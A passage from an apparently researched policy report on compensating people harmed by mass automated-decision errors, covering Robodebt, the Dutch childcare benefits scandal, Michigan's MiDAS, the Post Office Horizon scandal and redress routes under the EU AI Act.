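The databases have the same gap. OECD's *Uber Fined €825 Million for Automated Driver Account Suspensions Without Due Process* records that the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber for suspending drivers by software between 2020 and 2022 without enough human oversight. The summary gives the size of the fine but not whether any driver got an account or lost earnings back. The AI Incident Database's guide lists redress as a type of response, but editors can record only what someone has made public. Both databases could make a useful and cheap improvement by checking each serious case again after a year and recording whether anyone had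 notified, reinstated or paid the people harmed.

A legal duty to report faults and notify the people affected would do more, and two existing duties suggest how it could work. Under EU data protection law, a company that leaks personal data generally has 72 hours to tell the regulator, and must tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. An American carmaker that finds a safety defect has to tell the federal regulator within five working days, write to the owners and fix the cars for free.

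For AI decisions, the report should also trigger a look-back review. Suppose a lender discovers that its software has been attaching other people's debts to customers with common names. The lender saves the logs and the model version, then reports the fault, the dates, and the 20,000 refusals it could have affected. Rerunning those applications with correct data changes the result for 900 people. The lender reopens their cases, and the regulator checks a random sample of the other 19,100. If a sample of 300 contains no missed errors, the share of missed errors among the 19,100 is very likely below 1%, or about 190 people. The regulator closes the report only once the lender has stated how many people it has notified, accepted and compensated.

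The main objection to tying compensation to incident reports is that companies would report less. If there were 100 faults, for example, a confidential scheme might reveal 60, while a scheme with mandatory repayment might reveal only 30. The confidential scheme could prevent more future harm, but it would not compensate people already harmed. The best answer is probably to protect the employee who reports a fault while leaving the company liable for it. Similarly, in aviation, the FAA's waiver can spare a pilot a penalty but does not take away anyone's right to sue. Penalties for concealing a fault would also have to exceed the cost of repairing it.

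Notices also have limits, as the poor response to them in the Massachusetts drug-laboratory cases showed. So when the result of a rerun is clear, the lender should correct the decision first and then write to explain the correction.

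## How are errors that hit thousands of people undone?

When one fault produces thousands of wrong decisions, someone has to stop the system, find the people it harmed and decide what to pay them. Australia, the Netherlands, Michigan and Britain have all had to do this. Only the Dutch case involved a machine-learning model, and much of the harm there came from the law. Australia's Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS mostly applied simple rules, and the British Post Office's Horizon software had no AI in it.

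### Robodebt

Many Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. From July 2015 the government took people's income from tax records, averaged it over the fortnights it covered, and compared the average with what they had reported each fortnight. If the average was higher, the person had to explain the difference or repay the supposed overpayment.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, A$26,000 in total, and claims a benefit for the other 13, when she earns nothing. Averaging assigns her A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she truthfully reported no income. In a simplified version of the real rules, the benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

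- Her true entitlement in a fortnight without work is A$550.
- Her entitlement according to averaging is 550 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$100.
- Her false debt is 13 × (550 − 100) = **A$5,850**.

Averaging income works for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but people on benefits often have casual or seasonal jobs. Justice Murphy wrote in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) that this should have been obvious to the senior officials in charge.

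The people who received the letters noticed the error first, because they knew what they had earned. From 2017, members of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals ruled that averaging could not establish a debt. The government kept using the method, and the ombudsman's 2017 inquiry did not settle whether it was lawful.

In 2019, two test cases brought by a legal aid office forced the government to address whether the debts were lawful. After Madeleine Masterton sued, the government recalculated her debt as zero and argued that the court had nothing left to decide. It also cancelled the debt of Deanna Amato, whose tax refund it had seized, but that November it conceded in court that her debt had no legal basis. It stopped relying on averaging alone the same month.

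Finding the victims was fairly easy because the Australian government had a record of every debt. It had unlawfully demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). In 2020 it promised to cancel the debts and refund the money, and most people did not have to apply. A class action settlement then added A$112 million, which The Conversation describes as interest.

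That settlement turned out to be too low. When Murphy approved it in 2021, he saw little evidence that officials had known the scheme was unlawful. The Royal Commission later found such evidence, and in September 2024 a group of claimants appealed to have the settlement set aside. A year later the government agreed to pay another A$548.5 million (Services Australia, *Notice of proposed settlement*, 2025). This includes A$475 million for compensation, up to A$60 million for administering the settlement, and A$13.5 million for legal costs. On 23 June 2026 the court approved the deal, added a claim for misfeasance in public office (deliberate or reckless abuse of official power), and admitted people who had developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone with a Robodebt.

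About 125,000 people registered for a share of the settlement, according to Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. The company that funded the lawsuit takes A$35 million of the compensation. After small payments to the named claimants and independent lawyers, about A$440 million remains, or roughly A$3,500 per person if the administrators accept everyone and pay out all the money. Any money not paid out goes back to the government.

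Most of this money is still unpaid. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026, says people who choose a fixed payment should receive it by March 2027. Those who want an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended. The government also has to change several laws so that the compensation does not reduce people's benefits, as the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax* explains. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost of Robodebt to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, over three times what the scheme collected.

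### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Parents in the Netherlands received childcare benefit in advance, and the tax authority later checked whether they were entitled to it. From 2013, a risk-scoring model ranked applications by how likely they were to contain errors. Officials examined those with the highest scores and decided what to do, so these decisions were AI-assisted. The model's inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, which the country's data protection authority later found discriminatory.

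The law, rather than the model, determined how much the authority demanded back. The authority and the courts read the law as all or nothing, so a parent who could not prove that she had paid her full share of the childcare costs could lose the whole year's benefit. If she had received €12,000 and could not document €300 of her own payments, the authority would ask for all €12,000, although a proportionate demand might have been a few hundred euros. If it decided, often on thin evidence, that she had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, it also refused her a normal payment plan.

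Fixing only one of these faults would have left much of the harm in place. An unbiased model would have selected families more fairly, but the authority would still have ruined them over missing paperwork. If only the law had been milder, foreign parents would still have faced more checks, though most would have owed little. Many families also came under suspicion without the model, because investigators targeted everyone who used a particular childminding agency, so not all the victims were harmed by an algorithm.

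Eva González Pérez, a lawyer whose husband ran a childminding agency, was one of the first to notice. In 2014 the authority stopped the benefits of many of the agency's clients at once, so she could see a pattern that no single parent could. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families and recommended compensation. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised that same year that it had acted unlawfully and should pay, but managers set her memo aside. From 2018 two journalists, one at Trouw and one at RTL Nieuws, and two members of parliament pursued the story until it became a national scandal.

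Parents who went to court mostly lost, because the highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing reading until October 2019. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, shortly after promising each victim at least €30,000.

Parents had to register for compensation, and the authority then assessed each case. In February 2026 the responsible minister told the Dutch parliament that officials had finished assessing the more than 69,000 registrations at the end of 2025. Not all of these parents turned out to be victims, but those who were had received an average of €40,400.

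Even if every registered parent had qualified, payments at that average would have cost about €2.8 billion. The government has budgeted €11.3 billion for the whole operation, according to answers to parliament reproduced on berthub.eu. The rest has to cover further damages, parents' other debts, and payments to children and former partners, as well as administration.

The largest remaining problem is compensating parents whose losses exceed what they have received, for example because they lost a home. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) acknowledges that some have waited a long time for a final settlement. Parents can claim through two routes, which have paid an average of €72,937 and €26,000, according to a parliamentary document on 1848. The government says that different people use each route, so the gap does not prove that the second underpays,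 but it gives parents reason to worry about choosing the wrong one. The parliamentary document also reports that a pilot meant to settle objections faster did not do so.

### MiDAS in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency began using software called MiDAS in October 2013. It compared what benefit claimants had reported with their employers' records, and a mismatch could start a fraud case. One cause of false mismatches, as in Robodebt, was that MiDAS could spread a worker's quarterly pay evenly across the quarter, including weeks when she had not worked.

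MiDAS then sent the person a questionnaire, often to an online account she had stopped checking after finding a job. If she did not reply within ten days, it could find her guilty of fraud without anyone looking at the case. The penalty was four times the disputed amount, so a supposed overpayment of $1,000 became a debt of $5,000 before interest. The state collected such debts from people's wages and tax refunds.

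Lawyers for unemployed people noticed the problem when client after client had been accused of fraud in nearly identical terms. A union and several claimants sued in federal court in April 2015, and that summer the agency stopped letting the software decide fraud cases alone. But it did not finish reviewing its past findings until August 2017, after the state had settled the lawsuit.

This look-back review reversed most of the findings.

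| How the agency had found fraud | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

An often-quoted error rate of 93% comes from an earlier, partial review. Human involvement probably reduced errors, although staff may have handled different kinds of cases than the automated system did. The agency still reversed nearly half of the findings in which a person took part. It refunded about $21 million.

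Refunds did not compensate people for bankruptcies or lost homes, and a second lawsuit over those losses took much longer. Legal News reports that the plaintiffs sued in 2015 because the state had seized their pay and tax refunds without due process. In 2019 the state's supreme court ruled that people had six months to act after the state took their money. The ruling saved some claims but excluded people whose money had been taken earlier. The State of Michigan's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022) confirms that the ruling reduced the number of people who could share in the eventual settlement.

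Another ruling in July 2022 let the claimants seek damages, according to SBAM's *$20M Set Aside To Settle Unemployment False Fraud Suit* (2022), and the state then agreed to pay $20 million. To get a share, claimants had to submit one form by 5 April 2023 and another by 14 April, according to the State of Michigan's *Wrongful unemployment class action settlement deadlines approach in early April* (2023). A court gave the settlement final approval in January 2024, and the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) promised payment within three months.

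More than 3,000 people shared the $20 million settlement, according to Pitt McGehee Palmer Bonanni & Rivers' *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval*, so the average was at most about $6,700 before lawyers' fees. One of the class's lawyers says in Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused* that everyone in the class would get back more than they had lost. That may be true of the class, but the agency had reversed about 44,000 findings, and most of the people affected by those findings could get a refund but no damages.

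### The Post Office's Horizon software

The Post Office began installing Horizon in its branches in 1999. Bugs in the software could make money appear to be missing, and the Post Office held the subpostmasters who ran the branches liable. It prosecuted 700 people in England and Wales between 1999 and 2015, according to the National Audit Office's *Government's compensation and financial recognition schemes* (2026). It wrongly blamed thousands more for losses, and many of them covered the losses with their own money.

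Subpostmasters were the first to notice Horizon's errors. Alan Bates disputed his branch's figures and lost his contract in 2003, then organised a campaign with others. Computer Weekly published seven subpostmasters' stories in 2009. In 2015 a former engineer at Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, told the BBC that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had denied.

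The Post Office kept insisting that Horizon was reliable, and the legal presumption that computers work correctly helped it in criminal trials. In 2016, 555 subpostmasters sued together. They won a ruling in December 2019 that bugs could have caused the shortfalls, but most of their £42.75 million settlement went to the company that had funded the case. For a time they were worse off than people who had not sued, because the Post Office had agreed in the settlement to compensate others in full. The government announced a separate compensation scheme for them in 2022.

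Identifying people with convictions meant searching old and incomplete records. The Ministry of Justice's *Quashed convictions management information* (2025) counts 944 records of possible convictions in England and Wales, 40 of which contained too little information to trace. People who had repaid false shortfalls without being prosecuted were harder to find. The Post Office expected a few hundred of them to apply to its first compensation scheme, but 2,417 applied by the original deadline, and it could not afford to pay them without the government's help.

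By 31 July 2026 the schemes had paid £1,666 million to more than 13,300 claimants. The table combines the UK government's *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026) with its *Post Office Horizon redress legal costs data as of 30 June 2026* (2026). The last column covers the cost of the lawyers who set up and ran each scheme, not the claimants' own lawyers.

| Scheme | Claims received | Claims settled | Paid | Legal cost of running it, as a share of redress |
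|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon Shortfall Scheme: neither convicted nor part of the lawsuit | 14,609 | 12,260 | £1,026m | 9% |
| Group Litigation Order Scheme: sued, not convicted | 486 | 457 | £235m | 5% |
| Horizon Convictions Redress Scheme: convictions quashed by statute | 535 | 505 | £319m | 1% |
| Overturned Convictions Scheme: convictions quashed by courts, closed in 2025 | – | – | £68m | 26% |

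An appeals scheme for people unhappy with their shortfall award has paid another £17 million. By October, total compensation had passed £1.7 billion and 87% of claims had been settled, according to *Post Office scandal* (Lloyd, 2026).

In July, 2,349 shortfall claims were still unsettled, and only 26 of the 572 people registered for the appeals scheme had settled through it. The government did not announce a scheme for relatives of the worst-affected postmasters until March 2026. It has since opened an investigation into software that branches used before Horizon. Taxpayers have paid for the compensation, and Fujitsu's contribution remains unresolved. In June a parliamentary committee urged the company to make an interim payment "immediately", according to the Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*.

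### Why individual wins did not stop the systems

Losing one case usually costs an organisation very little. The average Robodebt was about A$4,100, so the government lost about that much by conceding a case, whereas a binding ruling against averaging would have put all A$1.763 billion at risk. The government therefore had a strong incentive to concede to anyone who looked likely to win, as it did with Masterton, and keep collecting from everyone else. It also did not appeal the tribunal decisions against it, so no higher court could use those cases to set a precedent.

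The Post Office could also keep its defeats quiet. In 2004, after an expert criticised Horizon, it settled with Julie Wolstenholme, who had run a branch in Lancashire. The terms were confidential, so other subpostmasters could not find out about her success. Three years later it won a case against Lee Castleton, who had no lawyer, over a shortfall of about £26,000. The court ordered him to pay £321,000 in costs, and other subpostmasters could find out about that result.

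A Michigan judge who cancelled one fraud finding had no power to switch off the software. In the Netherlands, few parents won their cases while the highest court supported the authority.

The faults were discovered once somebody could compare cases. González Pérez could compare families from an entire agency, the Michigan lawyers saw one client after another, and Bates found other subpostmasters who had each thought they were alone. Whistleblowers and journalists then supplied evidence that the victims could not get themselves.

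The organisations could have made the same comparison much earlier. If Australia's benefits department had recorded why it lost each tribunal case, "averaging is not proof" would have appeared repeatedly in its 2017 records. But the department already had enough information to stop Robodebt and chose not to, so better records alone would not have stopped it.

### Automatic refunds or applications

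The share of victims who benefit depends heavily on what they have to do to get paid.

| Repair | What the person has to do | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt refunds | Usually nothing | Owed to about 381,000 people, most paid without applying |
| Second Robodebt settlement | Register by a deadline | About 125,000 of 433,000, or 29% |
| Horizon scheme for people who sued | Claim through a lawyer | 486 of 492, or 99% |
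| Horizon scheme for quashed convictions | Reply to a letter and claim | 535 of an estimated 740, or 72% |

These rates are not strictly comparable. A quashed Horizon conviction is worth at least £600,000, while the average Robodebt payment is about A$3,500, so people have much more reason to apply for Horizon compensation. Still, the refunds reached people who would never have complained, and a 99% rate is possible when every eligible person is on a list and has a lawyer.

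An organisation can refund people automatically only if it has an accurate record of what it took from them. Australia had one, so it could return the money without asking anyone for proof. It did not know who had borrowed from relatives, become ill or lost a job because of the debt, and could only learn this from the people affected. It is therefore best to refund what the records show straight away and take claims for further losses afterwards. Australia and Michigan both eventually did this, though the second step took years.

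If people do have to apply, a letter with a simple offer can prompt many more of them to claim. *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* (Hyde, 2026) recalls that a television drama made the scandal famous in January 2024. A fixed offer of £75,000 was available from March, but the Horizon Shortfall Scheme had received just 4,267 eligible claims by the end of October. Claims jumped only when the Post Office wrote to 19,700 potential claimants about the offer, between October and December. By the end of January 2026 it had received 12,463. The approaching deadline must have contributed too, but publicity and an easy offer had clearly not been enough without the letters.

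The Post Office's offer drew a much better response than the notices in the Massachusetts drug-laboratory cases. Those notices invited people to start a legal challenge, whereas the Post Office offered a definite sum to anyone who could prove their identity and eligibility.

### Fixed sums or assessed losses

Under all the Horizon schemes, claimants can take a fixed sum or ask for an assessment of their losses. The National Audit Office compared the two options in January 2026. Times are average working days from a complete claim to final payment, except for the convictions scheme, where they start when officials confirm that someone is eligible.

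| Scheme | Fixed sum | Time | Average assessed award | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortfall | £75,000 | 95 days | £226,000, counting only awards above £75,000 | 247 days |
| People who sued | £75,000 | 24 days | £724,262 | 147 days |
| Quashed convictions | £600,000 | 81 days | None assessed yet | – |

For people who sued, the official waiting time starts only once they have gathered their evidence. Counting from registration, claimants waited 224 days for a fixed sum and 521 days, or about two years, for an assessment. They may have to use medical records and old tax returns to show what they lost more than 20 years ago, and the Post Office holds some of the records they need.

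Although assessed awards have been much higher, some people may still do better with the fixed sum. People with large losses are the most likely to ask for an assessment, and an assessment of a small loss could come out below £75,000. The average for all assessed shortfall claims, including those settled before the fixed sum existed, was £58,000. But someone without a lawyer may not know whether her loss would be assessed at more than the fixed sum. In the scheme for people who sued, where the government pays for lawyers, 43% of settled claims had involved a challenge to the first offer. Claimants' groups told the auditors that some challenges had raised an offer tenfold.

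The UK government has promised a new appeals process, with funded legal advice, for people who accepted a fixed shortfall award (*Government responds to Horizon Inquiry report recommendations*). Claimants can also go back to the fixed sum within three months of their first assessed offer. Both changes reduce the risk of choosing wrongly between the two, although the appeals process makes a fixed award less final than it was meant to be.

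Fixed sums save on legal fees but can still be expensive. When the Post Office introduced the £75,000 award, people who had settled for less received the difference. These top-ups have cost about £120 million, more than the £90.6 million the Post Office has spent on lawyers to run the whole scheme. Some claimants now receive far more than they lost, and Dutch members of parliament have asked how often this happens with the €30,000 minimum. The better argument for a fixed sum is that many victims are elderly, the evidence has often disappeared, and overpaying some victims does less harm than making everyone wait.

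Neither Horizon method would suit small errors. The shortfall scheme has cost about £7,400 in legal fees for each settled claim, which is more than the average Robodebt debt. Running the second Robodebt settlement should cost about A$455 per registered person. Most AI errors that affect thousands of people will probably be closer in size to a Robodebt debt than to the loss of a business, so the Robodebt settlement is the more useful model.

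Who runs the scheme also matters. Hyde argues that the slow and adversarial handling of Horizon claims came more from the Post Office's own approach than from its lawyers. Legal costs fit this to some extent. Lawyers' fees for running the Post Office's Overturned Convictions Scheme came to 26% of redress, compared with 1% for the similar scheme the government set up later. But the later scheme offered a fixed sum from the start, and everyone it had paid by January 2026 had taken one, which could also explain the difference.

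### Legislation or appeals

Courts began quashing Horizon convictions in December 2020 and cleared 111 people. On a single day in May 2024, an Act of Parliament quashed all the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland that met its criteria. By October 2025 officials had identified 611 people in England and Wales whom the Act had cleared, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Victims* (2026). At the courts' pace of about 32 people a year, clearing those 611 people would have taken until the early 2040s.

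Many people did not know that their convictions had been quashed, so officials had to match old court records with the criteria and then find current addresses. They had notified 574 of the 611 people by late October 2025. Officials had initially assessed 29 people as ineligible before finding that they qualified. Under Scotland's separate law, officials had assessed 100 cases and found 64 quashed convictions by February 2026, according to the Scottish Government's *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences (Scotland) Act 2024 implementation*.

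The main objection to overturning convictions by legislation is constitutional. Judges decide whether someone is guilty, and a parliament that can overturn hundreds of verdicts for good reasons could later do so for bad ones. The British Act also probably cleared some people who had stolen money, since nobody examined the evidence in each case. The government accepted this and asked people to declare, before receiving compensation, that they had not committed the offence. This seems a reasonable compromise given how long innocent people had already waited.

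Broad criteria also exclude some people. The Act for England and Wales left out convictions that the Court of Appeal had already upheld, so someone who had appealed early and lost could be worse off than someone who had never appealed. It also left out cases brought by the benefits department, which prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters, according to Computer Weekly's *'It beggars belief' as DWP 'drags its heels' over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

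Undoing most wrong AI decisions would not require legislation. An agency can usually withdraw its own decisions, as Australia did when it cancelled the Robodebts, and a company can reopen an account or a loan application at any time. Legislation is useful mainly when a court judgment prevents the correction, as with the Horizon convictions, or when the law itself causes the harm, as in the Netherlands.

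People whom such a law leaves out must rely on a review of individual cases, which can be very slow to begin. In February 2025 the government announced a review of the benefits department's prosecutions. In November 2026 members of parliament complained in UK Parliament's *Prosecutions of postmasters review* (2026) that the government had still not appointed anyone to lead it.

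## Does the EU AI Act give harmed people a workable route?

Australia, the Netherlands, Michigan and Britain each had to invent a way to repair mass errors after the harm had happened. The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, gives people some standard ways to find out about a decision and complain about it, but no right to have it reversed or to be compensated. For uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, most of these measures will have little effect before 2 December 2027, and after that they will apply mainly to new or redesigned systems.

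### Six provisions

The table covers the articles that a harmed person, or someone acting for her, could use. Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces the current wording of articles 85 and 86 and the fines.

| Article | Who can use it | Against whom | What the recipient must do | If the recipient does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26(11), notice | Anyone about whom a listed high-risk system makes or helps make a decision | Deployer | Tell the person, without being asked | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
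| 85, complaint | Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act | Any company or public body with duties under the Act, through the market surveillance authority | The authority must take the complaint into account | The Act gives the complainant no remedy |
| 86, explanation | A person whom the decision seriously affects | Deployer | Explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision | She can sue; penalties depend on national law |
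| 87, whistleblowing | People who learn of a breach through their work | Usually their employer | Follow up the report and not retaliate | They can go to an authority, and sometimes to the press |
| 77, access to documents | Public bodies that enforce fundamental rights | Market surveillance authority | Hand over documents, obtaining them from companies if necessary | The body falls back on its other legal powers |
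| 110, collective action | Approved consumer organisations | Businesses | Defend the case in court | The court can order the business to stop, or to pay if other law allows it |

The duty to give notice is the broadest. Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) point out in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for Austria's social affairs ministry, that it covers any decision about a person that a listed system helped with in any way. The right to an explanation is narrower because it requires a serious effect. Notice could close one of the worst gaps in redress. But when the police use a high-risk system, the Act defers to a separate directive that lets governments delay or withhold information to protect an investigation. A suspect in Europe could therefore be as badly informed as the people arrested in Miami.

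Anyone can complain under article 85, even if no decision has affected them, so a consumer group could report a lender after running its own tests. But the authority does not have to act. The European Parliament's 2023 draft would have required it to keep complainants informed, and would have let them go to court if it did nothing. The final Act contains neither rule, and Wendehorst and Dorffner report that legal scholars regard an article 85 complaint as closer to a tip-off than a remedy.

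The AI Act sets no deadline for answering a person harmed by an AI decision, although EU law does set deadlines for answering others who report a breach. Under EU whistleblower law, an employee is generally entitled to feedback within three months, or six in complex cases. A national authority can ask the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, to investigate a system the office supervises, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) requires the office to say within four months whether it will.

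A complaint can still help her indirectly. When authorities set a fine, they must consider how many people the breach affected, how much damage they suffered, and what the company did to reduce it, so a lender facing a large fine has a reason to reopen its refusals before the fine is set. The AI Office can also order a company to keep data and documents, which would preserve the records an investigator needs to reconstruct a decision. However, it supervises only some systems, mainly those a company builds on its own general-purpose model and those inside the largest online platforms. A bank that buys a credit tool from another company stays under national supervision.

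### The limits of article 86

Article 86 applies to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, except critical infrastructure. The list includes recruitment, exam marking, public benefits, credit scoring, life and health insurance pricing, policing and migration. It leaves out some of the decisions people most often want to challenge. Software that detects financial fraud is exempt from the credit category, so if a bank's monitoring system wrongly flags a customer as a fraudster, Article 86 gives them no right to an explanation. Tenant screening and account closures by online platforms are not listed either. A tenant-screening score like the one that kept Mary Louis from renting a flat would qualify only if a court treated it as an assessment of creditworthiness.

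The deployer must also have made the decision "on the basis of" the system's output. The Act's preamble narrows this to decisions based mainly on the output, but Wendehorst and Dorffner argue that any use that could substantially influence the result should count. They add that a deployer of a high-risk system cannot avoid giving an explanation by claiming that it gave the output little weight. Their reading would matter for employers like those in Britain who classified their screening tools as mere decision support.

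National or EU law can create exceptions to the article 86 right to an explanation, which applies only where no other EU law provides one. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European federation of consumer organisations, says that article 86 does not apply if data protection law entitles someone to an explanation. Wendehorst and Dorffner think that a 2023 court ruling on credit scores, which broadened the data protection rules, removed much of the need for a separate right. Article 86 will probably matter most for AI-assisted decisions that rely heavily on a score.

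A person can ask for the explanation in any form, even orally. The article sets no deadline for the answer and, as Hospes, Müller and colleagues (2025) note in *Enlightenment 4.0*, doesn't specify in detail what information a company must provide.

Article 86 is also missing from the list of breaches for which the Act itself sets fines. Wendehorst and Dorffner conclude that each country must still provide effective penalties, though it can choose between fines, warnings and other measures. If a bank ignores a request, the borrower can sue for the explanation. To get compensation for a financial loss, she would have to prove three things:

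- the bank broke article 86
- this kept her from challenging the refusal effectively or in time
- her challenge would have succeeded

To prove the last point, she more or less has to win the case that she could not bring because she had no explanation. The opinion recommends that Austria also allow compensation for non-financial harm, which would make suing more worthwhile.

Cheaper routes also have gaps. Austria has eight state-recognised bodies that settle consumer disputes for little or no money, but they handle disputes that arise from a contract, and someone who was refused a loan has no such contract. The EU has been revising its rules on these bodies. The version that national governments approved in November 2025 covers events before a contract, but only if the parties later signed one.

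### Staff, equality bodies and consumer groups

Article 87 applies the EU's whistleblower directive to breaches of the AI Act. The directive bans retaliation, and an employer that dismisses someone who made a report has to prove that it had another reason. An analyst who reports that a credit model is attaching strangers' debts to applicants could use this protection. But the directive does not require anyone to contact the applicants.

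Article 77 gives public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, access to documents that the Act requires. If the documents are not enough to determine whether a breach occurred, the body can ask the market surveillance authority to have the system tested. This is the best tool in the Act for exposing a model that underrates a whole group, and an equality body could use the results in a discrimination case. A harmed person cannot demand the documents or the testing herself, but she can ask the body to seek them.

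Under the 2026 amendments, these bodies now request the documents from the market surveillance authority, which must obtain any missing ones from the provider or deployer without undue delay. They can still ask companies directly where other laws give them that power. The new procedure could help a small equality body with no technical staff, but where the authority is slow or not yet working, the body will have to wait.

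Article 110 adds the AI Act to the list of laws that approved consumer organisations can enforce in court on behalf of many people. It has applied since 27 July 2026. This route covers only consumers harmed by businesses, so rejected job applicants and benefit claimants will usually fall outside it. The organisation also has to show a breach of the Act and find a right to compensation in another law.

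### Whether article 86 applies yet

The amending law, Regulation 2026/1744 or "the omnibus", came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the AI Act was due to apply. It postponed the first three sections of chapter III, which define high-risk systems and contain the main duties of providers and deployers, including the duty to give notice. These sections now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The reason given in the regulation is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready on time.

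Article 86 is in chapter IX, which the omnibus did not postpone. The article has therefore applied since 2 August 2026, according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

Lawyers differ on how much of the Act has been postponed. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) states without qualification that the obligations of providers and deployers of listed high-risk systems start in December 2027, which would seem to include the duty to explain decisions. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* limits the delay to chapter III and warns that other obligations for high-risk systems are unaffected. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* likewise says that duties the amendments don't specifically address keep their old dates. The consolidated text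 supports this narrower reading, under which article 86, the right to an explanation, is already law.

A bank has a good argument that it does not yet owe anyone an explanation under article 86. The article covers only "high-risk" systems, and the omnibus postponed the section containing the rule that makes the uses listed in Annex III high-risk. On this view, no credit model will legally be high-risk until December 2027. A borrower could reply that the omnibus did not postpone Annex III itself, which names credit scoring, and that a bank needs no technical standard to explain its own decision.

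The bank's other argument, which is harder to answer, rests on article 111(2). If a high-risk system was on the market before the main duties start on 2 December 2027, the Act applies to it "only if" its design changes significantly from that date on. The rule exempts both providers and deployers from everything except the bans on prohibited practices. Every credit model in use today is already on the market, so article 86 formally applies now but probably has no practical effect before December 2027, though a court could disagree.

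Two courts have already asked the EU's Court of Justice about article 86. In a Bulgarian case between the telecoms company Yettel and a customer, the court asked whether the customer can demand the algorithm and whether she can insist on human review, possibly by a judge, according to Covington's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025). In the other case, according to EU Law Radar, the court asked whether it is enough that an expert has checked the software's result using professional skill and experience. Smith's *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (May 2026) argued that neither case could succeed under article 86 yet, and that timing was only one of the problems.

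It is also uncertain how many of the 27 member states have an authority that can handle a complaint. The chapter requiring them to set up authorities has applied since August 2025, yet almost a year later the omnibus cited the "delayed establishment of national competent authorities" as a reason for postponement, without listing the late states. Once named, an authority also needs its own procedure for handling complaints under article 85. Counting the working authorities would require checking in every state whether the authority has staff and a way to receive complaints from the public.

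### One refused borrower, now and in 2028

The borrower in the earlier example scored 27 when she needed 30 because her file listed a stranger's missed payment. If she lived in Austria and a bank refused her in December 2026, the AI Act would not yet require the bank to tell her that software had scored her. If she guessed this and asked for an explanation under article 86, the bank could reply that its model is exempt.

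She can complain to the market surveillance authority, which for a bank is normally the financial supervisor. But the bank's main duties under the Act have not started, so she has few breaches to allege. The ban on social scoring has been in force since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. It might apply to a bank that marked applicants down for behaviour unrelated to lending, but it does not help her, because the error in her case was a payment recorded against the wrong person.

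Now suppose the refusal comes in 2028, from a model that went on the market that January. The bank has to tell her that it used a high-risk system, and she asks for an explanation. She would have passed without the missed payment, so it should count as a main element of the decision. She sees the missed payment in the bank's reply and knows that it is not hers. This reply helps her more than a letter telling her to earn another £3,000.

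The AI Act does not require the bank to correct the file, run the application again or lend her the money. For those, she has to rely on other laws, such as data protection law, or on the bank's goodwill. If she complains to the authority, she needs to point to a breach of the Act, such as untrained staff overseeing the system, and one wrong entry may not be enough. She should complain quickly, because the Act generally requires deployers to keep a system's logs for only six months.

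She would learn much less if the fault were in the model, because an accurate explanation need not reveal it.

Her position in 2028 is worse if the bank uses an older model.

| | December 2026 | 2028, new model | 2028, unchanged older model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that AI was used | No | Yes | No |
| Explanation under article 86 | Probably not | Yes, unless other EU law already provides it | No |
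| Complaint to the authority | Possible, but few breaches to allege | Possible, with more duties to rely on | Possible, but few breaches to allege |
| Reversal or compensation | Only under other laws | Only under other laws | Only under other laws |

Whether a model is exempt depends on when one of the same type first went on the EU market, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* also explains. A bank could start using a model in 2029 and still be exempt because the provider sold the first copy in 2027. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but private lenders have no such deadline. If the bank sends the borrower no notice, she cannot tell whether it used an exempt model, broke the law or used no AI at all.

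The exemption could also discourage repairs. A provider that finds a serious fault in an old model may have to redesign it, and a significant redesign brings the model under the Act. It is less clear whether retraining the same model on new data would count as a significant redesign. Lenders retrain their models regularly, so if it does count, those models would soon lose the exemption.

### Product safety or individual rights

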